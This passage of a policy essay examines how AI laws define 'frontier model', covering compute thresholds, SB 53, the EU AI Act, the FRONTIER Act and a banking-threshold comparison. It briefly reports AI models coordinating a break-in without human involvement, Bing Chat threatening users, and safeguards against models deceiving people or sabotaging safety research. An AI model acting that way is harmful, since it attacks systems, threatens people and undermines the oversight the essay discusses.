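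Regulators could reduce the remaining uncertainty by applying whichever threshold was in force when training began. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds, and mention minimum periods between changes. But giving companies more notice means setting the threshold with older information. With a year's notice, it would be set when the largest training runs used only a quarter or a fifth as much compute as the largest runs when it takes effect.

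## Whether the laws settled what the terms mean

Closure, in Pinch and Bijker's sense, requires one meaning to prevail, its rivals to fall out of use, and the groups concerned to stop arguing about which meaning is right. The EU's unfinished review of its compute threshold doesn't show that the laws failed to bring closure, because people can disagree about where to set the threshold and still agree that compute is what makes a model "frontier".

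### How far California's wording has spread

American legislators have largely settled on one meaning of "frontier model". New York dropped its own definition in favour of California's. Illinois seems to share it, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats all three states as covering foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Massachusetts is considering a bill with California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by the Washington think tank CSIS. Michigan's pending bill is the exception because it relies on spending. It covers developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models within a year.

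The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word but changes several of the terms around it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced its rules for frontier models as this separate bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee.

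| Term | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | No revenue test | Revenue above $50 million | No revenue test |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Similar to SB 53 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over three years |
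| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a single incident | Not limited to a single incident | Harm from a single incident |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |

"Large frontier developer" would therefore mean different things under California law and the federal bill. A startup that trains a frontier model, earns $40 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI over three years would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but not under California law. The reverse would be true of a conglomerate that trains a frontier model and has $20 billion in revenue but spends only $600 million on AI over the same period. Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested a test similar to the federal bill's, with annual spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger for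 regulation.

The FRONTIER Act changes even the passages it copies from SB 53. SB 53 ties a frontier developer's status to the compute that "the person has used", and those words are the best evidence that the law does not cover a firm such as Airbnb when it fine-tunes someone else's model. The FRONTIER Act omits them, which weakens that argument but does not quite defeat it. The bill also counts compute from any "substantial modification", whereas SB 53 counts compute from "material" modifications. It defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, which may involve no training.

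The leading companies have mostly accepted California's approach. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal policy would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, borrows at least California's description of harm. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Neither that report nor Hashim's longer critique, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), gives the draft's definition of a frontier model. The draft is therefore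 evidence that the term "catastrophic risk" has spread, but not that the 10^26 compute threshold has spread with it.

Researchers have started to use the threshold in California's SB 53 too. In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues used it to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada do not qualify, because estimates of training compute put the models of Mistral AI and Cohere below the threshold. Yet the study also keeps the older, relative meaning of the term, describing frontier models as those "at or near the state of the art". It calls the 10^26 figure a "capability threshold", although the figure measures compute.

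### Rival meanings that remain in use

Several prominent definitions of "frontier" still depend on what the best models can do. The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition requires a model to "exceed the capabilities currently present" in the most advanced models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, define a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced models, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits, uses a broader definition that includes general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

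GPT-4.5 shows how far these definitions differ from California's. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, lists it as one of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it will always be a frontier model under SB 53. But newer models had clearly overtaken it by the end of 2025, so by December 2026 it was more than a year behind. The table compares it with a hypothetical new model that equals the best on the market and took 8 × 10^25 operations to train.

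| Definition | GPT-4.5 in December 2026 | New model that equals the best |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum, read literally | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Seoul commitments | Not frontier | Frontier |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not frontier | Frontier |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

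SB 53 and the auditing proposal classify each of the two models differently. The EU Act classifies both models the same way, but uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "frontier".

The Forum and Seoul definitions are older than SB 53, so they show only that other definitions existed before the statute. The auditing proposal is better evidence that competing definitions persisted, because it appeared in January 2026, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Its many authors include Markus Anderljung, who helped write the danger-based definition of 2023, Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the California Report, and Yoshua Bengio. According to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Still, people who knew the legislation well co-wrote a paper with a different definition. They had a practical reason, because an auditor wants to examine the systems that matter now, regardless of the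 resources used to train them.

In November 2026, Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras still found "no single agreed definition" of frontier AI. Some of the definitions they describe use relative capability, some combine capability with danger, some use a statutory compute threshold, and another combines capability with size and compute. They also describe a view that dismisses the phrase as hype that distracts people from present harms. The legal definition has joined the others without replacing any of them. The researchers also suggest their own definition, in which the frontier could be the smallest model that does a job properly.

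This evidence is weaker than it looks. The danger-based entry repeats the 2023 wording, so the list shows that researchers still cite old definitions, but not that many people act on them. The paper also argues for cheap, small models, which is a motive to resist any definition that equates the frontier with size. Still, the terms would be settled only if the old meanings had fallen out of use, and they plainly haven't.

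### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

"General-purpose AI" has had even less success outside the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers led by Schwab searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They worked from the original texts and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found no rule in one of the four areas they studied, they recorded the absence as a finding.

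To compare definitions, the study built one of its own from six features:

1. large scale, in parameters or training compute;
2. the ability to perform a variety of tasks;
3. training on vast amounts of unlabelled data;
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems;
5. advanced performance; and
6. potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk.

The study traces the concept to the EU AI Act but defines it differently. Its definition combines general-purpose models with two features, advanced performance and high impact, that the Act reserves for systemic-risk models.

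Schwab and colleagues found 101 relevant documents, of which 42 defined general-purpose AI or something close to it, with 52 definitions in total. More than two thirds of the definitions left out the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of the EU's concept. Many instead covered "generative AI" and listed what it produces, such as text or images. Only the EU's definitions included all six features the researchers looked for, partly because the researchers had drawn those features partly from the EU Act.

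Of the 20 binding instruments in the study, 15 imposed obligations without defining the class of models. The five that defined it were the EU AI Act, two Korean instruments, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. Non-binding guidance and strategy papers defined it more often. Only the EU and Korea used a capability trigger (which the study takes to include compute thresholds) or let officials designate particular models.

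Those 15 instruments don't necessarily reflect disagreement about what general-purpose AI is, because the study also included laws that target harms such as voice cloning, provided they explicitly cover AI-generated material. A legislature can ban fraudulent voice clones without deciding which models are general-purpose. The finding does show that most of these jurisdictions have not needed the EU's category for the binding rules they have made so far. The EU's meaning has not prevailed there, mostly because there has been no dispute over it. The study left out American law, so it doesn't show how far California's definition has spread within the United States.

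### Who is still arguing

People in Washington now argue less about which models count as frontier models. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft at length because it would let evaluators certify themselves, require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model, and override state laws. He does not object to its definition of a frontier model. This is imperfect evidence, but critics who thought the definition was the main problem would presumably have said so. In 2024, by contrast, the fight over SB 1047 was largely about which models and developers it covered.

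Some questions of definition remain open. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the clause overriding state laws on "frontier AI" was not precise enough, so that broader phrase can still cause problems even where "frontier model" does not. Semafor reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, which would require legislators to define a much harder term. In Europe, governments and experts are still pressing the Commission over the 10^25 threshold.

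Some sociologists doubt that closure is possible for generative AI. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that a bicycle or a lamp has a fairly limited range of uses, whereas generative AI is a medical, educational, creative and professional tool at once. They suggest that agreement on what makes such a system transparent may be "perpetually deferred". In their survey of 400 users, builders and policymakers, all three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, but their priorities changed with the situation.

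That reasoning helps explain why "frontier model" has a more settled meaning than "frontier AI". The statutory term is used mainly to decide who has certain duties, while conference organisers, auditors, critics and salespeople use "frontier AI" for different purposes.

Smith and colleagues also ask whose meaning prevails. In their survey, 53% of builders but only 28% of end-users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well. According to CSIS, the debate over frontier definitions involved much the same companies, academics and campaign groups in Brussels and the American states, and voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent. Any agreement among the participants may partly reflect how few others had a say.

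### Whether the law moved the flexibility elsewhere

An alternative explanation is that legislators moved the disagreement into other words rather than ending it. That would be true only if disputes about the later terms continue an earlier dispute about "frontier". Vagueness in those terms is not enough to show this, since nearly every statute contains vague words.

The EU AI Act did not settle what "significant generality" means. The term is flexible enough that the Commission had to rule that a very large speech-transcription model lacks it. People already disagreed in 2023 about how general a general-purpose model must be, and the Act wrote that uncertainty into law, though the Commission's guidelines have since reduced it. California's "generality of output" is about as vague, but this rarely matters because few developers would use 10^26 operations to train a narrow model.

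The laws came closer to settling what "catastrophic risk" means. The danger-based definition of 2023 referred to "severe risks to public safety", and SB 53 made the idea of severe harm more precise by replacing that phrase with a number of casualties, a sum of money and a list of causes. Phrases such as "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight" are still unclear. For example, if a model planned and carried out a cyberattack while a criminal approved each step without reading it, lawyers could dispute whether that oversight was meaningful.

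The definition is also still changing. SB 53, the June federal draft and the July bill all keep the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but they would treat some harms differently. The June draft dropped the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and the July bill restored it. The July bill also extends the clause on help with weapons to cyber weapons, and it covers any assistance that is not publicly available, whereas SB 53 requires expert-level help.

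The safety frameworks that developers write for themselves fit the rival explanation best. In 2023 one group of researchers used dangerous capabilities to decide whether a model was frontier. Under SB 53, those capabilities matter only after a model has been classed as frontier, when each large developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. One company might act when a model can help a biology student through a dangerous procedure, and another only when it can help someone with no training, and both can comply with the law. Companies now decide which models are dangerous in their own documents, where the definition of the term once did so.

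California has a loose common version of catastrophic risk and lets each developer keep a tighter one for its own use. Star described this arrangement for boundary objects, but in California a statute now requires it.

The FRONTIER Act would leave companies less freedom by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. But under the bill, licensed private organisations would also assess the very largest developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

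That standard leaves much to judgement. Suppose one assessor thinks a model has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and another puts the chance at one in 100. The first estimate implies 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second implies 100. Each assessor would still have to weigh those deaths against benefits such as faster drug research, and the bill provides no common scale for doing so. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences by approving each organisation's methods, but could hardly remove them.

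Anthropic's draft would leave still more open. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This is odd, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "qualified" evaluators and for governments and industry to set standards for them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as an incomplete translation of that framework into legislative language.

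Legislators reduced the flexibility in defining the scale of harm and which models count, but left most of it in the judgement of whether a particular model is too dangerous. So the rival explanation, that they only moved a fixed amount of flexibility from one term to another, is right about danger but wrong as a general rule.

### Closure by redefinition

Only one term, "frontier model", gained a settled meaning, and only in American legislation. This was not rhetorical closure, in which people come to see the original problem as solved, because hardly anyone maintains that danger begins at 10^26 operations.

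The agreement on a compute threshold is closer to Pinch and Bijker's other kind of closure, in which somebody redefines the problem. But the air tyre won over its opponents by winning races, and the compute threshold has not beaten capability tests in any comparable contest. It spread largely because states and companies wanted the same rule everywhere, and California's was available. People can agree on a rule for that reason without thinking it is the best one.

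Agreement of this kind can also break down easily. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the federal figure rose to 3 × 10^26, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model under California law but not under federal law. But the bill would also override state rules on frontier AI safety, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. Congress could therefore remove the competing state definitions, but it could not make auditors, researchers or the European Commission use the word "frontier" in the same way.

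## What precision gained and what flexibility it cost

Companies and regulators have worked under these definitions since 2025, and their experience provides some evidence of what people can do with a numerical definition that they could not do with a loose one. Most of this evidence concerns a few large companies that any sensible definition would cover.

### When a crude rule is worth having

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer examined why anyone would want a rule that sometimes leads to the wrong result. He imagined a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one has misbehaved. The ban is meant to spare customers annoyance, but it does so imperfectly, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog and admits a screaming child. A doorman who judged whether each animal would annoy anyone would be treating the ban as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, the ban is a rule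 only if the doorman applies it even where it fails to serve its purpose. He called such a rule an entrenched generalisation.

Schauer accepted that a wise and well-informed doorman would do better without the rule. He defended rules because real decision-makers are often neither wise nor well informed, and their mistakes can be worse than those a rule causes. Rules also save effort, settle who has the power to decide, and let people plan.

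Suppose there are 20 AI models and five are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 12 of them, including four of the dangerous ones, so it wrongly includes eight and misses one. An official who tests every model and is right 80% of the time would also miss one but would wrongly include only three, which is better. An official who is right only 60% of the time would miss two and wrongly include six. The threshold is then the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as regulating a harmless one.

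Over-inclusion is therefore acceptable when tests are poor and duties are light. SB 53's duties are fairly light, since it mainly requires large companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. The EU's duties are heavier, so covering a model that poses no systemic risk does more harm, but the Act lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk. Schauer described a similar arrangement, in which officials follow a rule unless the reasons against it in a particular case are unusually strong.

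Under-inclusion is harder to accept than over-inclusion because hardly anyone has a reason to complain about it. A company that the law covers by mistake can hire a lawyer to object, but the people an exempt model might harm don't yet know they are at risk.

### What developers can know in advance

A company can compare its planned training compute with a threshold before it trains anything, so lawyers can give it simple advice. The law firm Steptoe, in its client note *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, tells providers to estimate their total compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if it is over the threshold. Lawyers could hardly give such useful advice about whether an unbuilt model will be among the most advanced in the world.

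Companies do seem to be acting on the EU definition. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025, but it does not name those that have notified it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice list OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

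There seems to have been no public dispute over whether SB 53 covers a particular company. That could be because the definition is clear or because the cases are easy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Companies that fine-tune other developers' models are harder cases, and the law's wording leaves them unsure whether it covers them.

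Outsiders gain much less certainty than developers do, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI had counted two models above 10^26 operations by April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill. The Brookings article nevertheless states that no current model exceeds that figure and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were true, the law would cover nobody, including the companies on the article's own list.

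Small companies gain certainty too, since a startup that trains only small models knows it is exempt. That certainty matters more when someone proposes heavier duties. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier and had warned Newsom that young companies often could not afford to comply with state rules. In the same article, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies by raising their competitors' costs.

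Kimura's worry depends on the duty reaching small companies. If the legislature applied the duty only to large frontier developers, a company with $40 million in revenue would be exempt. A phrase such as "leading AI developers" would not assure that company of an exemption. The legislature can still lower the threshold later, and Brookings reports that some venture capital investors expect that even indirect pressure to comply would raise costs for the startups they fund.

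### Enforcing without proving danger

The AI Office did not have to show that any model was dangerous before it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026), although the Commission has not published the full list. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models.

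Researchers outside government can also use the definition. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports on a search for these summaries. The researchers could not have counted the missing ones without knowing which providers had to publish them. But the count also shows that a clear duty does not guarantee compliance. The researchers found some of the 39 almost by accident, on pages that did not appear in simple searches.

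New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how a vaguer definition can fail. Employers must publish a bias audit only if a tool plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and they largely judge that for themselves. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 published audits. They could not tell which of the other employers were breaking the law and which had no tool that it covered. They called this "null compliance", and Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a warning to AI legislators.

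A count of operations leaves less room for that kind of judgement, but regulators still depend on the developer to report it. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society and other groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until it does, a company could understate its compute and fall outside the systemic-risk category, much as the employers fell outside the hiring law.

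### Agreement and hidden disagreement

A numerical threshold also lets people act together while they disagree about what is dangerous. One legislator may fear biological weapons, another may fear models that escape human control, and a third may think both unlikely but want companies to publish more. All three can vote for a law that starts at 10^26 operations. OpenAI's change of position fits this pattern, since its request concerned what covered companies must do, not which companies are covered. But the agreement may be shallow, because a threshold that affects so few companies gives everyone else little reason to object.

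Defining a term precisely can also reveal that people never agreed on its meaning. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) extends Star and Griesemer's idea of a boundary object with the "counterfeit boundary object", a term that each group wrongly believes the others read as it does. Groups that share a genuine boundary object know that they read it differently.

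They coined the phrase for psychological words that people apply to AI agents, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". A manager who hears that an agent is learning may think experience changes it, as it would an employee. The developer may mean only that training adjusted the model's parameters before release. The manager might then trust the agent with more work after a few good months, assuming it has matured.

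Specialists mostly knew that others used "frontier AI" differently. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the "match or exceed" definition but cites several rivals and a paper that rejects the phrase altogether. The wider public debate was less clear. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions on their draft report, and some showed confusion about "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence". Someone who read the final report, which gives Alibaba's QwQ-32B as an example, could easily have thought that SB 53 would regulate that model. Anyone who can estimate the model's compute can now find out that the law almost certainly does not.

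A dispute over OpenAI's safety framework is a better practical example, though it concerns a company's duties and not the definition of a frontier model. The leading companies had already written such frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety non-profit, lists earlier versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law made it possible to penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework.

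In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of violating SB 53. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous", while Calvin, the lawyer who had worked for a sponsor of SB 1047, said it did not look ambiguous to him.

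That version of the framework had been public for about ten months. People may not have noticed the two readings because little depended on which was right. Or OpenAI may have chosen the reading that suited it. In either case, the law gave people a reason to argue about the text.

A precise legal definition can mislead people if it keeps an ordinary word. Someone who hears that California regulates "frontier models" may assume the law covers the best models. The European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* can also mislead providers who read nothing else. It presents training compute above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, as enough to make a model general-purpose, but the Commission's own guidelines treat these only as indications.

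### What drops out of view

Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Estimates of training compute put its models below the threshold in California's SB 53, so the law probably does not require the company to publish or report anything. The index grades companies' practices, so a low grade does not show that Mistral's models are dangerous. But a regulator might reasonably want to know more about a company with that grade, and SB 53 provides no way to request that information. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 addresses possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends that later legislation not rely on computing power alone.

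Such models can lose scrutiny only if they received it before. California had no frontier AI law before SB 53, so exempt companies are no less regulated than they were. Some of them also have voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, including Cohere, whose models also appear to be below California's threshold. The threshold would reduce scrutiny if such companies abandoned their policies because they were not frontier developers under the law, or if researchers stopped testing their models. There is no clear evidence that either has happened.

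The definitions also treat each model separately, while some of the harm comes from what people build with them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had worked together through message boards, without human involvement. The danger depended on the models' access to tools, a network and one another, which training compute does not measure. In answers that predate August 2026, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

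Legislatures still have good reasons to attach duties to the model. Its developer controls it before release, and the same model can run in thousands of agents. A large frontier developer's framework under SB 53 must also address risks from internal use, which includes agents the company runs itself. This cost comes from choosing to regulate the model, since a legislature could define an agent just as precisely, for instance as a system that can act over a network without a person approving each step.

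The claim that the term "frontier model" distracts officials from agents is unproven, and there is some evidence against it. Uuk relays a report that after the break-ins the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe how the word "model" could steer attention. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users and declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft said that long conversations made the model "confused", and it limited their length. The researchers suggest that if Microsoft's engineers had described the outputs as drifting out of their expected range, they might have thought sooner of software to detect the drift, but they admit that they cannot prove this.

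Risks from wide use are a clearer omission. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a model's impact depends on how many people use it and what they use it for, and that the impact is greater if the model helps decide who gets a job or a home. Compute doesn't measure the number of users or the kind of use. The EU can consider the number of users when it designates a model, but the two states cannot. Their defenders can answer that a law on catastrophes need not cover everything, because other laws deal with use. By mid-2025, Colorado had enacted a duty of care for algorithmic decisions, and Utah required chatbots in various settings to identify themselves. But that answer depends on how strong those other laws are, and legislators can weaken or repeal them without changing the definition of a frontier model.

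### The same number in law after law

SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act all use the figure that began as a placeholder in President Biden's executive order. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices in governing a technology can constrain later ones for a long time, and the reuse of this figure looks like a small example.

A threshold of 10^26 operations has a different effect now than it did in October 2023, when nobody had yet trained a model with that much compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026. Legislators who choose this threshold now are regulating products on the market rather than preparing for future ones. That requires a different justification, but the debates over the state bills were mostly about other things.

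When states copy the same threshold, companies have to apply one test instead of several. If 10^26 has no clear scientific basis, neither does 2 × 10^26, and a different arbitrary number in each state would add cost without adding safety. This is a good reason for states that legislate at about the same time to choose the same figure, but it does not justify keeping that figure for years.

Exact wording also favors some groups over others, even among those that had cooperated. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. By February 2026, the EU's Code of Practice had 29 signatories, but *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital rules, reports that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed and that xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code also covers copyright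 and transparency, and signing it has legal consequences that the Seoul promises lacked, so the definition is probably not the main reason for the difference.

That difference is the best reply to the complaint about lost cooperation. Companies found it easy to agree on "frontier AI" in Seoul partly because nobody could fine them for breaking their commitments. If a law with penalties had kept the loose phrase, courts would have had to settle its meaning, and the companies that could spend the most on lawyers would have had an advantage. Some people also lose when a legislature votes on a definition, but they know beforehand what they have lost and can try to change it.

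### The $250 billion line for banks

Bommasani and colleagues mention that the Federal Reserve scrutinizes US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. This threshold is older than the AI thresholds, and its history shows what can happen when a legislature revises one.

Congress first set the threshold at $50 billion, in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. Critics said this covered regional banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. New York Community Bancorp responded to the threshold by keeping its assets just below it for several years. Some observers quoted by Brookings expect AI companies to do the same with thresholds of 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue.

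In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion where the Fed saw a need, but the Fed relaxed many of those rules for them the next year. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. Signature Bank, with about $110 billion, failed two days later. The government treated both failures as a risk to the whole financial system and guaranteed all deposits at both banks.

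In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, and then its own supervisors, who had seen problems but not acted forcefully enough. It also found that the looser rules had contributed. Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of its required liquid assets at the end of 2022, and supervisors would have had a clear breach to cite. This doesn't prove that $50 billion was the right threshold, since most banks between the two thresholds survived. But Congress had raised the threshold to relieve medium-sized banks, and two of those banks soon proved important to the whole financial system.

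The most important lesson for the EU is that the Fed made too little use of its power over banks below its threshold. The Commission has a similar power to designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but it has postponed the criteria for doing so. It will depend on that power more if it raises the threshold to 10^26. California and New York have no such power.

In other respects, the comparison makes the AI thresholds look better than they are. A bank's size is part of the danger because a bigger bank's failure hurts more people, whereas training compute harms nobody directly. Auditors check a bank's assets, but hardly anyone checks a developer's compute. Congress took eight years to raise the banking threshold fivefold, while the compute used to train the leading AI models grows almost that much in a year.

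### Costs of precision and costs of compute

Some of these problems would arise with any exact test, and others come from counting operations. The table compares a compute threshold with an exact capability test, such as a minimum score on a set of hacking tasks, and with a broad standard, such as "models that could cause severe harm".

| Problem | Compute threshold | Precise capability test | Broad standard |
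|---|---|---|---|
| Misses dangerous models that took little compute | Yes | Not if it tests for that danger | Not if officials notice them |
| Misses risks from wide use | Yes | Yes | Not if its wording includes them |
| Rewards developers for staying just below the line | Yes | Yes | Less, since there is no exact line |
| Goes out of date | Yes | Yes | More slowly |
| Gives no firm answer before training | No | Yes | Yes |
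| Outsiders cannot easily check the result | Yes | Less so, if they can test the model | Yes |

A precise threshold rewards developers for staying just below it and needs regular updates. The other problems come from what is measured, not from precision. A threshold based on compute can miss a dangerous small model, and one that measures only the model misses the effects of wide use. A threshold based on the number of users would correct that last problem and be just as exact.

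A capability test would replace some of these faults with others. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated the model as High as a precaution. If a statute had used that threshold to assign duties, a more cautious company would have been covered, while a less cautious one with the same evidence could have claimed to be exempt. A capability test would also still rely on proxies, as a compute threshold does. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work alone for long periods, so it used other tests instead.

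Test scores also vary by chance. Suppose the law covers any model that completes at least 70 of 100 independent hacking tasks, and a model has a 72% chance of completing each one. It will score below 70 about 29% of the time. A developer that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would have nearly a two-in-three chance of falling outside the law. A regulator could forbid this by fixing the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the time it has, but each of those rules would need its own definition and updates.

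A legislature can also define precisely who is covered but leave the duties broad. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for frontier developers, such as that their systems should be safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn more. They argue that detailed rules are easier to enforce but soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Their advice is about duties, so it is compatible with a numerical threshold for coverage. SB 53 roughly combines the two, setting an exact threshold and requiring covered companies to write their own safety plans.

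As a condition, however, Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outside experts to closely oversee how companies apply the principles, because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. In the Codex dispute, the public comparison of OpenAI's conduct with its plan came from a watchdog group, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.
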